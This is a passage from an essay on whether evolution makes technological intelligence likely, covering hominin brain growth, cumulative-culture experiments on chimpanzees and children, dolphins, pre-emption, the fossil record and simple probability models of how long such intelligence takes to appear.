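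Of these lineages, only our own developed human-level technological intelligence. Dornhaus, in *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not “Intelligent”*, expects that life elsewhere may well produce good problem-solvers that learn and use tools, but not minds like ours. The animals in this section fit that expectation at least as well as they fit Conway Morris's. The New Caledonian crow may come closest to technological intelligence like ours. It cuts probes from leaves in designs that differ from place to place. Mussini takes these differences as a hint that the crows have improved on an older design in steps, though without the open-ended improvement of human technology.

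## The step from clever animals to technological humans

The third premise is that human-level technological intelligence lies further along the path that crows, dolphins and apes have already taken. If so, more evolution of the same kind might take some of them the rest of the way. But if humans needed something that doesn't come with bigger brains and better problem-solving, we can infer much less from those animals about how likely the last step was.

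### From ape-sized brains to 1,350 cubic centimetres

Hominins are humans and all their extinct relatives since the split from the chimpanzee line, between about five and ten million years ago. *Hominid Brain Evolution* (Schoenemann, 2013) lists brain volumes and dates for more than a hundred fossil skulls, though researchers have since redated or renamed some of them.

| Hominin | Age in millions of years | Brain volume in cubic centimetres (cc) |
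|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus* | 6.5 | about 365 |
| *Ardipithecus ramidus* | 4.4 | about 300 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.7–3.0 | 387–550 |
| *Australopithecus africanus* | 3.1–2.5 | 400–560 |
| *Homo habilis* | 1.9–1.5 | 509–687 |
| *Homo erectus* and close relatives | 1.9–0.2 | 600–1,260 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 0.8–0.1 | mostly 1,100–1,450 |
| Neanderthals | 0.13–0.04 | 1,172–1,740 |
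| Fossil *Homo sapiens* | last 0.2 | 1,090–1,775 |

The earliest hominins had brains about as big as those of living chimpanzees (about 280 to 450 cc). Hominin brains grew little for the first three million years. Then, starting between three and two million years ago, they roughly tripled in volume to today's average of about 1,350 cc. Over some 120,000 generations, the increase averaged less than 0.01 cc per generation. Part of the growth accompanied an increase in body size. Two skulls of *Australopithecus africanus* suggest a body mass of about 27 kg, compared with about 66 kg for living humans. By Jerison's formula, that difference would account for a rise of about 80% in brain size, but the actual rise was about 200%.

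Schoenemann sees no obvious jumps in brain size in the fossil record. Some appear when comparing species, but anthropologists tend to put larger-brained fossils in the genus *Homo*, so a jump may result from how they classify the fossils. He thinks a fairly constant increase is the most likely interpretation.

Brains also grew in separate hominin branches. Brain size in *Paranthropus*, a group of heavy-jawed hominins that left no living descendants, rose from 410 cc in a skull 2.5 million years old to 475–545 cc in East African skulls about a million years younger. On Java, seven *Homo erectus* skulls from Sangiran average about 920 cc, and six much younger skulls from Ngandong average about 1,150 cc. Neanderthals and modern humans, whose lines had separated by about 430,000 years ago, both evolved brains that often exceeded 1,400 cc. Monkeys' brains did not grow in the same way over this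 period, which suggests that something about how hominins lived either favoured larger brains or made them easier to sustain.

This parallel growth makes it unlikely that everything depended on one lucky mutation in one population. But the populations were close relatives with very similar bodies, like the *Anolis* lizards on their separate islands, and some of them interbred. Neanderthals and modern humans also inherited most of their brain size from their common ancestors. Three skulls from Atapuerca in Spain, from around the time the two lines separated, have brain volumes of 1,125 to 1,390 cc. We can therefore learn from these cases what tends to happen once a lineage has started down the hominin path, but not how often lineages start down it.

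Neanderthals made tools from several parts, worked bone, used fire and wore ornaments. Mussini considers it unknown whether they could have built a technological civilization, and modern humans may have displaced them before they had the chance.

Hominins could also do a lot with small brains. *Homo floresiensis*, a small hominin from the Indonesian island of Flores, had a brain of about 417 cc. Yet Arold (2021), in *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor*, notes that it made stone tools as advanced as those of hominins with brains three times as large.

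### Evidence for continuity

In 2009 the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues counted the cells in four human brains, using the method that Olkowicz later used on birds. They found an average of about 86 billion neurons, with about 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex. That is close to the number expected for a primate brain of that size. A rodent brain with as many neurons would weigh about 35 kg, because rodent species with bigger brains also have bigger neurons.

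This result shows that humans did not need a new kind of brain tissue. But the comparison is with a hypothetical primate with our brain size, not our body size. A gorilla weighs nearly twice as much as a human but has less than half the brain volume. The neuron count doesn't explain why only one primate lineage grew such a large brain.

The changes in development also look fairly ordinary. Arold explains that the human brain grows large mainly because its fast foetal growth continues into early infancy, which took changes in the activity of a few regulatory genes. Mice given a more human-like pattern of activity in one gene, *Pax6*, developed a primate-like increase in the cells that produce neurons. Similar changes could in principle evolve in other lineages.

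However, Schoenemann stresses that the human brain is not simply an enlarged chimpanzee brain. The primary motor cortex, which controls movement, is only about a third as large as expected for a primate brain of our size, and the primary visual cortex is about 60% as large. Other parts must therefore be larger than expected, probably including the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning. Growth may also have changed how the brain is organized. As brains get larger, their wiring does not increase enough to connect every area directly to every other, so the cortex divides into more specialized areas. An equation based on 19 mammal species predicts about 150 such areas in humans and 100 in chimpanzees. If that is right, the same pattern of growth, carried further, could still have produced abilities that smaller brains lack.

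Comparing human and animal abilities supports the same conclusion, but less strongly than it first seems. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) quotes the neuroscientists Gerhard Roth and Ursula Dicke, who found "no higher cognitive abilities that are unique to humans in a strict sense". They meant that every such ability has precursors in other animals. Other animals also use tools, solve problems and follow another's gaze. But almost everything in evolution has precursors. For example, feathers and forelimbs preceded flight in birds, but most animals with forelimbs never evolved flight.

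The psychologist David Premack's rule of thumb is that great apes can normally match children of about three and a half, but not older ones. *The Evolution of Intelligence* (2013) describes a task in which an animal points to one of two amounts of food and receives the other. Chimpanzees who had learned number symbols chose the smaller amount, and so got the larger, when numerals stood for the food. They failed when they saw the food itself. Human children begin to pass the same test between the ages of three and about three and a half.

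Mussini argues for continuity from the speed of human evolution. Hominins went from an ancestor resembling living apes to *Homo sapiens* in under ten million years. The last part, from the common ancestor with Neanderthals to people who painted pictures and had religion, took only tens or hundreds of thousands of years. Earlier steps, such as the origin of complex cells and the origin of animals, were hundreds of millions of years or more apart. He concludes that the final step is unlikely to be what delays the evolution of technological species.

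But a change can happen quickly once it starts and still take a long time to start. The gene duplication that let Lenski's bacteria eat citrate happened in a single cell division, after some 31,000 generations in which no such change had succeeded. The speed of the hominin change shows that no slow process, such as the build-up of oxygen in the air, was needed to get from apes to technology, but it doesn't show that many ape-like lineages would make the change.

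### The cultural ratchet

Those who think humans needed something more than animal cleverness usually point to cumulative culture. It lets skills build up over thousands of years without any change in the brain, so people can make things no one could invent alone, such as a radio telescope. Powell argues that cumulative culture depends on an unusual combination of traits and is unlikely to evolve again, even among species with "complex brains, sociality, and intelligence broadly conceived". Mussini agrees that it requires at least general intelligence, social life, tool use and some culture, but replies that these traits have evolved repeatedly, and often together.

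A simple model shows why the accuracy of learning matters so much. Suppose each generation keeps a fraction *r* of the skill it inherits and adds a fixed amount *a*. Skill rises until losses equal additions, which happens at the level

*S* = *a* / (1 − *r*).

If learners keep half of what came before, skill levels off at 2*a*. If they keep 90%, it levels off at 10*a*, and at 99% it reaches 100*a*. Raising retention from 90% to 99% is only a 10% improvement, yet it produces ten times the skill. A modest difference between humans and other animals in how well they copy or teach could therefore produce an enormous difference in technology, so the size of our technological lead does not by itself prove that we have a wholly new mental ability.

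The model doesn't explain why good learning would evolve. In 1996 the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson argued that the ability to learn difficult skills from others cannot easily spread while it is rare. An individual born with it gains little, because it could work out alone everything its companions know. Once a group has a store of difficult skills, better learners benefit and the ability can spread. This could explain why so many lineages become clever but never develop cumulative culture. It also means that cumulative culture probably began as a by-product of abilities that were useful for some other reason.

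The archaeological record fits the idea that large brains are not enough for technological progress. *The Evolution of Intelligence* dates the first handaxes, stone tools worked on both sides, to around 1.4 million years ago. They remained almost the only tools in the record for over a million years, and their design hardly changed. Over the same period, hominin brains grew by hundreds of cubic centimetres. Wooden tools, clothing and hunting methods rarely leave traces, so people may have been improving things that archaeologists can't see. But if the stone tools are representative, larger brains must have been a net advantage for a very long time without producing much technological progress.

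Language is an obvious candidate for what other clever animals lack, since it makes teaching far easier. Arold argues that its parts are not unique to humans, because young songbirds learn their songs from adults using brain circuits and genes similar to those humans use for speech. It is also hard to tell whether language started the accumulation of culture or developed along with it.

### Puzzle boxes

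In *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (2012), Dean, Kendal and colleagues gave the same puzzle box to groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys, and children aged three and four. Pushing a door aside released a poor reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further, to a better reward, and turning a dial let it slide further still, to the best one. The rewards were carrot, apple and grapes for the animals, and increasingly attractive stickers for the children.

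| | Time with the box | Reached stage 2 only | Reached stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 children | 2.5 hours per group | 4 | 15 |
| 33 chimpanzees | 30 hours per group | 4 | 1 |
| Capuchins, one group of about 20 | 53 hours | 2 | 0 |

The researchers trained one female in each of four further groups of chimpanzees to complete all three stages, but her companions did not do much better. The children helped one another, giving 23 spoken instructions, such as which button to push, and giving away rewards 215 times. They also copied what they had just seen more often than the animals did. All 15 children who reached the last stage had been taught, had been given rewards or had mostly copied others, but only 1 of the 8 who completed no stage had done so or received such help. Dean and colleagues concluded that teaching, imitation and generosity together make cumulative culture possible. They found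 no sign that theft of food, bullying by dominant animals or contentment with the first reward held the chimpanzees back.

Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020), in *Skills and motivations underlying children’s cumulative cultural learning*, then tested 35 children of similar age alone for 20 minutes each and found that children can reach the last stage without help. This undermines the conclusion about teaching and imitation more than it narrows the gap between species. A child can solve the box alone in 20 minutes, while chimpanzees in groups mostly can't in 30 hours, so the species may differ partly in individual problem-solving. Experience may also explain part of the difference, since nursery children have often played with buttons and dials.

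Reindl and colleagues also point out that researchers use two definitions of cumulative culture. One requires only that a skill improves as animals pass it on. Japanese macaques may meet this standard, because their ways of washing food grew more efficient over 60 years. The other requires a result that no individual could have invented from scratch, and so far only humans clearly meet it.

Later experiments narrowed the gap. Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, gave 66 chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary a kind of vending machine. To get peanuts, an animal had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open, drop the ball in and push the drawer shut. No chimpanzee managed it in three months. The researchers then trained one female in each of the two groups, and 14 others learned the skill after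 watching. This contradicts the theory that apes only reinvent methods and never copy them, although three months without success does not prove that no chimpanzee could invent this one.

Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) found in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* that even bumblebees can learn from trained bees to open a two-step puzzle box. If bees can learn from others what they would not discover alone, that ability can't be the scarce ingredient. But in both experiments humans supplied the invention by training the first animal. Cumulative culture also requires a group member to come up with the next improvement, and others to abandon the old method for it.

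Chimpanzees are reluctant to give up a familiar method for a better one. In *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, chimpanzees that had practised a laborious way of getting a food token watched another animal use a quicker one. Only a small minority switched while the old way still worked. When the experimenters made the old way much less efficient, most of those who had seen the alternative switched, and most of these later combined elements of what they had learned. Davis, Rawlings and colleagues (2022) ran a comparable test on 167 children aged three to five in *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children*, and most switched to the better method once they had seen it. Stone tools may be harder for apes. In *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools*, four chimpanzees failed to learn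 to make or use sharp stone flakes, though four animals are too few to settle what the species can do.

Field biologists make bolder claims. The primatologist Christophe Boesch argues that wild chimpanzees' methods of cracking nuts, taking honey and fishing for underground termites have accumulated in steps, since neighbouring communities seem to have added local refinements to a shared technique. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* takes his case seriously but notes that he infers this history from present differences between communities. *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture* lists similar claims for New Caledonian crows, baboons, pigeons, bighorn sheep and moose. In National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*, the primatologist Victoria Horner fairly summarised the chimpanzee evidence, saying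 that cumulative culture must be extremely rare in other species if it exists at all, but that the puzzle-box data don't show that chimpanzees completely lack it.

I would expect the studies since 2012 to move a defender of the further-ingredient view some way towards continuity.

### Wilson's preconditions

The biologist Edward O. Wilson thought that the ingredients were mostly physical and that a species had to acquire them in the right order. Scientific American's *Universality of Preadaptation for the Human Condition* sets out the list from his book *The Social Conquest of Earth* (2012):

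- Life on land, because technology beyond simple stone tools needs fire.
- A large body, because a small animal cannot carry a human-sized brain. Leafcutter ants farm fungus in air-conditioned nests but have made no significant further advance in 20 million years.
- Grasping hands, for making and handling tools.
- Meat, which is rich in energy and rewards cooperation, followed by control of fire.

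Wilson attributed human uniqueness to "the extreme improbability of the preadaptations necessary for it to occur at all". Cadell Last, who wrote the Scientific American article, answers that we know only one route to technology and cannot tell whether others exist. Last accepts that a technological species probably needs a fairly large body and some grasping organ, but suggests that a tentacle might be enough.

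The list explains why octopuses and dolphins failed, since they live in water, and why crows did, since they are small. It explains chimpanzees less well. They live on land, weigh around 54 kg, have grasping hands and hunt monkeys for meat. The only condition they lack is fire, which a species must already be quite intelligent to control. The earliest solid evidence of controlled fire is about 800,000 years old, by which time some hominins had brains of around 1,000 cc. Fire therefore looks more like a result of early brain growth than a condition for it, though it may well have helped with what came later. Something else must explain why our ancestors and those of chimpanzees went different ways.

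### Dolphins as a test

Dolphins have large brains but lack most of the other proposed ingredients. Their brain size relative to body size reached its present range about 15 to 20 million years ago. In 2014 Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated that the long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex. That is roughly twice the human number, although researchers who use other counting methods doubt that dolphins have that many.

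Dolphins are also social and have some culture. In Shark Bay, Australia, some bottlenose dolphins wear sponges on their snouts to protect them as they search the seabed, and they learn this mainly from their mothers. But they have no hands, and they can't light a fire. They have developed no technology beyond such simple tools, in several times the period it took hominin brains to triple in size.

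Dolphins are good evidence that a large brain, social life and some culture are not sufficient for technology. This is a problem for the view, suggested by Drake's remarks, that intelligence leads to technology by itself, but less of one for Mussini, who requires a combination of traits. We can't tell from dolphins which missing trait matters most, because they lack several at once, and even a dolphin as inventive as a human would have trouble making a knife.

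A better test of the mental ingredients would be a large-brained land animal that can handle objects. Elephants come closest outside the primates. They have probably had roughly their present relative brain size for at least 8 million years, and their trunks can pick up and use tools, yet wild elephants make little more than fly swatters. But their EQ is well below that of dolphins or apes, so someone who thinks relative brain size is decisive could still say that elephants' brains are too small for their bodies.

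### What a bigger brain costs

An adult human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest, or roughly 300 kilocalories a day. In other primates the share is usually closer to 10%. In human children it is far higher than in adults. Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues estimated in 2014 that at around age five the brain uses energy equal to about two thirds of the body's resting needs, and that children's bodies grow most slowly at about the same age.

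Large brains also take time to grow, and animals that have them need time to learn useful skills. In hunter-gatherer societies, women typically have their first child at about 19, compared with about 13 for wild chimpanzees. Each extra year before reproduction adds to the risk of dying without offspring. Birth is also risky because, although a newborn human has less than 30% of its adult brain volume, compared with about 40% in a chimpanzee, its head barely fits through the mother's pelvis. Obstructed labour, in which the baby cannot pass through without help, affects an estimated 3 to 6% of births worldwide and can kill both mother and child.

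Arold thinks that other species could meet these physical demands. They could eat richer food, process it with tools, forage together or save energy elsewhere in the body, and a more capable brain would help them do so. Powered flight required comparable changes and evolved several times. He therefore proposes instead that human-level intelligence is normally a disadvantage because the emotional and social complexity that comes with it does harm.

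Arold gives several examples. Capuchins spend much of their time on unproductive or harmful social behaviour, and at one well-studied site fights with other capuchins are the main cause of death. About one in four people suffers from a mental or neurological disorder, and some genes that help build complex brains also raise the risk of these disorders. On islands in Thailand, macaques that open shellfish with stones have severely depleted the shellfish, which could eventually make the skill useless. He speculates that our ancestors escaped these effects because their brains grew quickly while they lived at very low densities, typically about ten people per 100 square kilometres.

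I find this the weakest of the proposed explanations. None of the examples includes data on whether cleverer individuals leave fewer descendants, and Arold calls the capuchin case anecdotal. Rates of mental illness in modern societies are weak evidence about life in the Pleistocene, when the brain was growing. Hominin brains also grew for more than two million years in several populations, which is hard to explain if the added intelligence was usually harmful. Arold reaches the idea largely by eliminating other explanations, and he concedes that nobody can yet calculate how unlikely it is for one species to acquire all the necessary traits together. The rarity of that combination could explain our uniqueness even if intelligence has no hidden disadvantage.

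He is still right that intelligence evolves only if its benefits outweigh its disadvantages. Larger brains need more food, take longer to develop and make birth harder, which is enough to explain why most animals do not evolve them. Boyd and Richerson's argument explains why the benefits may stop growing before a species reaches cumulative culture.

### The odds on each view

Suppose that seven lineages on a planet have reached the intelligence of apes or dolphins, as in the middle count of separate origins on Earth. If each independently has the same chance *p* per million years of developing technology, the chance that at least one succeeds within *T* million years is about 1 − e^(−7*pT*). The values of *p* in the table are only illustrations.

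| Chance per lineage per million years | Within 10 million years | Within 100 million years | Within 500 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7% | 50% | 97% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.7% | 7% | 30% |

Continuity suggests something like the top row. If technology needs only more of what clever animals already have, it should not take long to appear on a planet with several such lineages. Powell's and Wilson's arguments suggest the bottom row or below it, because most clever lineages would lack at least one necessary trait. Arold's view is more pessimistic than any fixed *p*, since the chance of further progress would fall as a lineage became more intelligent.

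Earth's record rules out only a very high chance per million years that a lineage of clever animals produces a technological species. If the six lineages other than our own have each had about 15 million years at their present level of intelligence, they have had about 90 million years between them. At a chance of 1 in 10 per million years, we would expect about nine other technological species by now, unless the first one prevented the rest. At 1 in 100, we would expect about one, so finding none is unsurprising, and lower chances fit the record just as well.

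The evidence favours an intermediate position. The human brain seems to have changed by fairly ordinary means, and other animals have at least the beginnings of the learning that cumulative culture needs. But dolphins, elephants and a million years of handaxes suggest that a lineage can be intelligent for a very long time without its technology taking off. The inevitability thesis could still be right, because even a chance of 1 in 1,000 per million years makes success likely within a few hundred million years. But the result would depend on the kinds of clever animals a planet has. If Wilson is right about fire, technology could never take off on a planet covered entirely by ocean.

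## What follows from technological intelligence having arisen only once

Critics of the inevitability thesis argue that if a trait is useful and easy to evolve, many lineages should evolve it, as happened with eyes. Only one species has become technological, which Mayr and others take as a sign that high intelligence was never likely to evolve. Defenders answer that a likely outcome can still occur only once, and they have proposed several reasons why technological intelligence did.

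### The argument from uniqueness

In a post on Why Evolution Is True, Coyne compares human intelligence to feathers and elephants' trunks, calling it "an evolutionary one-off" and asking why it should be any more inevitable than the trunk. He also disputes the idea, which he attributes to Conway Morris, that life will fill every niche given enough time. Snakes have existed for 125 million years, he points out, and none eats grass. A defender could reply that there is no niche for a grass-eating snake, but Coyne objects that this makes the claim true by definition, because any niche that stayed empty would not count as one.

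Many other animals do eat grass, though, so this niche is empty only if the grass-eater has to be a snake. The comparison with feathers and trunks has a similar problem, because those are particular structures, and other animals fly, keep warm and grasp things without them. The radio-telescope test, by contrast, specifies only what a species must be able to do. But this doesn't help the defenders much, because only one species passes even this permissive test.

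In a comment under the post, Dawkins listed several dozen evolutionary origins for eyes, about a dozen for stings, four each for flight and echolocation, and one for language that can nest one phrase inside another. He concluded that such language was not inevitable on Earth but "not very unlikely either". The count supports the first claim better than the second, because anyone able to do the counting would find at least one case, however unlikely language was.

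The palaeontologist Nick Longrich makes a longer version of the argument in The Conversation. Australia's marsupials evolved separately from other mammals and produced counterparts of wolves, moles, anteaters and flying squirrels, but "no marsupial humans". Longrich warns that people who look only for convergence will find it everywhere and overlook important things that evolved only once, such as complex cells, sex and the bony skeleton. Even the famous convergences occurred within a single group, animals with muscles, guts and nervous systems.

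Longrich then imagines that intelligence requires seven unlikely innovations in a row: life, photosynthesis, complex cells, sex, complex animals, skeletons and intelligence itself. If each has a 10% chance, one habitable world in 10 million produces intelligence. If each has a 1% chance, one in 100 trillion does. These percentages are only illustrative. The inevitability thesis also starts with animals already in place, so only the last two steps, skeletons and intelligence, bear on it. For those two steps, the same percentages give one planet in 100 or one in 10,000. Either figure would refute the thesis, but only because he assumed that intelligence was unlikely.

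### Isolated continents

Lineweaver looks for places where evolution ran separately. As the continents drifted apart, some of their animals had little contact with the rest of the world for tens of millions of years. He told Mullen (2008), in *Revisiting The Science Behind Planet Of The Apes*, that New Zealand, Madagascar, India, South America and Australia were natural experiments of this kind. He estimates that the difference in relative brain size between humans and other apes took 2 to 3 million years to evolve, and that these lands were isolated for 10 to 30 times as long. South America was isolated for about 100 million years. In his view, none of these lands produced anything more humanlike than the animals it started with.

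Lineweaver's students sometimes suggest that many lineages are heading towards technology and humans got there first. He replies that we should then see others on the way. He suggests asking zoologists whether the cleverest animal on each isolated continent is any closer to building a radio telescope than its ancestors were 50 million years ago, and he expects them to say no.

They might well say yes for South America. The continent was less isolated than he implies, because the ancestors of its monkeys arrived from Africa more than 30 million years ago. Among their descendants, capuchins have evolved large brains and now use stone tools. In New Zealand, parrots called keas have used sticks to set off baited traps. These animals have moved some way towards complex cognition, but none has developed technology that keeps improving.

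The figure of 2 to 3 million years is also a poor standard for judging Australia and New Zealand, which had no apes, because it is how long the change took in a lineage that already had an ape's brain and hands.

These lands are fairly small, too. South America has about 12% of the world's land and Australia about 5%, while Madagascar and New Zealand have less than 1% each. If a region's chance of producing a technological species is proportional to its area, a hundred million years of evolution in South America is equivalent to about 12 million years on all the world's land, and 50 million years in Australia adds another 2.5 million. Including India and the islands brings the total to about 16 million years. If the world's land produced one technological species per 100 million years on average, the chance that all these places would produce none is about 85%. At one per 10 million years,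 it would be about 20%. The absence of technological species on the isolated continents is therefore some evidence against a very high rate, but little evidence against a moderate one.

They are more useful for testing the defenders' reply that competition from humans held other animals back. People reached Australia and the Americas only within the last few tens of thousands of years, so for nearly all of this time the animals there had no human competitors.

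### Pre-emption

A trait that evolved only once was not necessarily improbable, because the first lineage to evolve it may have blocked later origins. This is called pre-emption. Longrich says that, by definition, probable events happen often and improbable ones happen rarely or once, but that is true of events like dice throws, where one does not affect the next. Charles Darwin described an example of pre-emption in a letter about why new life does not keep forming from non-living matter. He thought existing creatures would instantly devour or absorb it.

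Mills and colleagues collect several versions of the idea. De Duve wrote of a "selective bottleneck", in which outside conditions allow only one of several options to survive. Conway Morris uses "incumbency" for cases where organisms hold on to a niche they already occupy. Dirk Schulze-Makuch and William Bains describe a related process as "pulling up the ladder", in which a successful group destroys the conditions it needed to originate, but not those it needs to survive. For example, life probably began in air without oxygen, and photosynthesis later added oxygen to the air.

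*Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* (Burnetti, Stroud and Ratcliff, 2026) examines a trait that has evolved only twice, the ability to live on the energy of light, although it first appeared at least 3.5 billion years ago. One system uses chlorophyll and the other uses retinal, a pigment also found in animal eyes. The researchers modelled how much energy each system obtains for a given amount of protein at different light levels. The chlorophyll machinery is at least five times as heavy as the retinal protein, but it gets more energy from each particle of light, so it does better in dim conditions. The retinal protein does better once the light exceeds about a twentieth of the brightest level in the model.

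A third system for living on light would probably be crude at first and lose to the existing ones at every light level. Burnetti and his co-authors think the retinal system came first, and that chlorophyll could still establish itself because, unlike retinal, it let organisms build their bodies from carbon dioxide. They argue that living on light may be fairly easy to evolve, and that its rarity is misleading. Their model is good evidence that a newcomer would fail today. But it can't show that newcomers kept appearing, so living on light may still be hard to evolve, even if existing systems can easily keep newcomers out.

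Lineweaver infers that evolution has no general tendency to produce heads, because all animals with heads descend from one lineage that lived 600 or 700 million years ago, and neither plants nor fungi ever evolved them. He admits that pre-emption is possible, since the first heads might have suppressed later ones, but says this would be difficult to establish.

Mills and colleagues suggest that humans may have prevented other technological species from evolving by dominating the niche and driving rival lineages to extinction. Chimpanzees, for example, seem unlikely to develop an industry while people are clearing their forests. But we would expect to be alone now even without pre-emption, because *Homo sapiens* has existed for only about 300,000 years. Even if Earth produced a new technological species every 10 million years on average, the chance of a second one appearing in that time would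 be about 3%.

Critics ask why no technological species evolved during the hundreds of millions of years before humans, when animals were plentiful and no earlier technological species existed to block one. Pre-emption can explain why a second technological species hasn't evolved, but not why the first took so long.

### Lost evidence

Other cases may have occurred and left no trace. Geerat Vermeij, a palaeontologist at the University of California, Davis, made a similar argument about evolutionary innovations in general in 2006. According to Live Science, he compared 23 innovations that biologists usually consider unique, including the genetic code, sex, feathers, turtle shells and human language, with 55 that had evolved more than once, such as eyes, ears and the injection of venom. Most of the unique innovations were more than half a billion years old, while many of the repeated ones were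 much younger.

Vermeij doubted that evolution had once worked differently, since that would mean the world had changed "in some peculiar way". He thought it more likely that many of the ancient innovations had evolved several times and that in each case all but one of the lineages had died out without leaving fossils. Mills and colleagues describe a second result of Vermeij's that supports this explanation. Vermeij looked at separate lineages that had evolved the same trait fairly recently, such as a tooth on the edge of the shell that some predatory snails use. Of the lineages with a fossil record, between half and three quarters contained five species or fewer, and groups that small could easily disappear.

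The amoeba *Paulinella chromatophora* shows how a second origin could go unnoticed. Plants and most algae can photosynthesise because one of their ancestors took in a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago. The bacterium's descendants became permanent parts of the cell, and biologists widely treated this as a unique event. But *Paulinella* took in a different photosynthetic bacterium only 90 to 140 million years ago, and that bacterium's descendants now depend on proteins made by the amoeba. Biologists know of three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. Mills and colleagues think that if these amoebas had lived and died out in the Precambrian, more than 540 million years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly not have recognised them as a second origin.

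*Paulinella* is also a reason not to rely too much on pre-emption, because it acquired its bacterium even though plants and algae were already flourishing.

The physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler argued in 1986 that a trait built by many genes is unlikely to vanish from a lineage without leaving traces in the lineage's descendants. They may be right, but this does not answer Vermeij's argument, because a lineage that dies out has no descendants to examine.

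Lost evidence is a much weaker explanation for the apparent uniqueness of human intelligence than for that of ancient traits. UC Davis' *Life, the Remake* describes human language as the one exception to the rule that unique innovations are mostly ancient. The rock record of the last few million years is far more complete than that of a billion years ago, and toolmaking animals leave stones and bones behind. Vermeij still expects language to reappear if the history of life were repeated, but his results support that prediction less than they support his predictions about ancient traits.

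However, a trait can also be unique because it is new, as flight was when only insects had it. Vermeij's more recent work suggests that unique traits that appear late are not especially strange. UC Davis' *Evolution of New Physical Traits in Mollusks has Declined* reports that he and Tracy Thomson identified 96 unique physical traits in the history of molluscs, the group that includes snails, clams and octopuses. Of these, 46 appeared in the first 96 million years, about one every 2 million years, and 50 in the 444 million years since, about one every 9 million.

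Vermeij now explains the pattern by saying that early events in a history are unique and later ones repeat them. This seems closer to a real change in how evolution proceeds, the kind of explanation he considered unlikely in 2006. It also weakens his earlier argument, because ancient traits may be unique for reasons other than missing fossils.

### Neanderthals

Mills and colleagues also suggest that humanlike intelligence may have evolved several times among the hominins. Neanderthals are the obvious candidates. Anthropologists still debate whether modern humans drove them to extinction. If we did, and if Neanderthals could have developed advanced technology, there would be at least one real example of pre-emption. The problem with timing would not arise, because the two species lived at the same time.

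This would add a second species to the count but hardly a second origin, because both species inherited most of their brain size from the same recent ancestors. The critics mainly ask why no other animal lineage produced anything like a hominin.

### An earlier civilization

In 2019 the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt and the astrophysicist Adam Frank asked whether another species could have built an industrial civilization on Earth millions of years before humans. They called this idea the Silurian hypothesis, after the intelligent reptiles in the TV series *Doctor Who*. Mills and colleagues, who include Frank, point out that palaeontologists have given it almost no serious attention. They argue that the traces of a civilization from the last 540 million years might be missing or hard to distinguish from the effects of natural events.

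Mussini tested the hypothesis indirectly. Even if every city had eroded away, the species that built them would have had ancestors and relatives. The fossil record lacks most species, but it covers whole families reasonably well. So if a civilization had existed, we might expect to find a family of animals whose brains grew larger over time and that had some of the other preconditions for technology.

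The best-known candidate for an earlier technological species is the "dinosauroid", Russell and Séguin's imagined descendant of the troodontids. Troodontids may have had grasping arms, but relative to body size their brains were only about as large as those of the early birds living alongside them, and crows and parrots took tens of millions of years more to evolve. The dinosauroid is therefore a guess about what troodontids might have become without the asteroid, and gives no reason to think that a civilization already existed.

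Other candidates are no more plausible. Pterosaurs had smaller brains for their size than any living bird, and much of their brain tissue controlled sight and movement. *Suminia*, a tree-climbing relative of the mammals' ancestors, had grasping feet about 260 million years ago, but they were suited to clinging to branches, and its skull shows no sign of unusual intelligence. Frank speculated about a mammal civilization in the Paleocene, when mammals' bodies were increasing in size faster than their brains. The palaeontologist Mark McMenamin even proposed that a giant relative of the octopus had arranged the skeletons of ichthyosaurs as artwork in the Triassic. Mussini objects that far simpler explanations exist, and that the proposal does not fit the known history of octopuses and their relatives.

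The test can't completely rule out an earlier civilization. Hominin brains tripled in size in less than 3 million years, and a lineage that rose as quickly and then died out might have left no fossils. But it would have had to evolve from something like an ape, and no such family has been found in older rocks, so an earlier civilization is unlikely. The mere possibility of one also doesn't help defenders of inevitability, who need actual examples.

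### How long a wait is too long?

The defenders' best reply is that there has been too little time. We can test it with a simple model in which technological species appear at random at a constant average rate. If the rate is *r* per million years, the chance that none appears in *t* million years is

P(none) = e^(−*rt*).

Suppose Earth produces one technological species per 100 million years on average, counting from about 500 million years ago, when animals were already diverse. We would expect about five by now, and the chance of getting none in that time is e^(−5), or about 0.7%. At one per 500 million years, the chance is e^(−1), or about 37%. On these assumptions, the long wait is strong evidence against the faster rate and almost no evidence against the slower one. The first technological species might prevent others from evolving, but that doesn't change these figures, because they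 concern the time before it appeared.

Animals from 500 million years ago probably had no real chance of developing technology, though. Lineweaver asks mockingly who occupied the intelligence niche back then, and suggests jellyfish. He is objecting to the idea of such a niche, but his example also shows why a constant rate is unrealistic. If jellyfish could not have become technological, the time when they were among the most advanced animals should not count as time in which technological intelligence could have evolved but didn't.

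The air may also have held too little oxygen for fire for much of Earth's history. Mills and colleagues report an estimate that a fire in the open needs at least about 88% of today's oxygen level, which Earth probably did not reach reliably until around 400 million years ago. Large-brained lineages with complex cognition are much more recent, and most reached something like their present abilities within the last 20 to 30 million years. The table shows the chance that no technological species appears after each starting point, using 25 million years ago for the large-brained lineages.

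| When the clock starts | Length of wait | One per 10 million years | One per 100 million years | One per 500 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse animals | 500 million years | practically zero | 0.7% | 37% |
| Enough oxygen for fire | 400 million years | practically zero | 1.8% | 45% |
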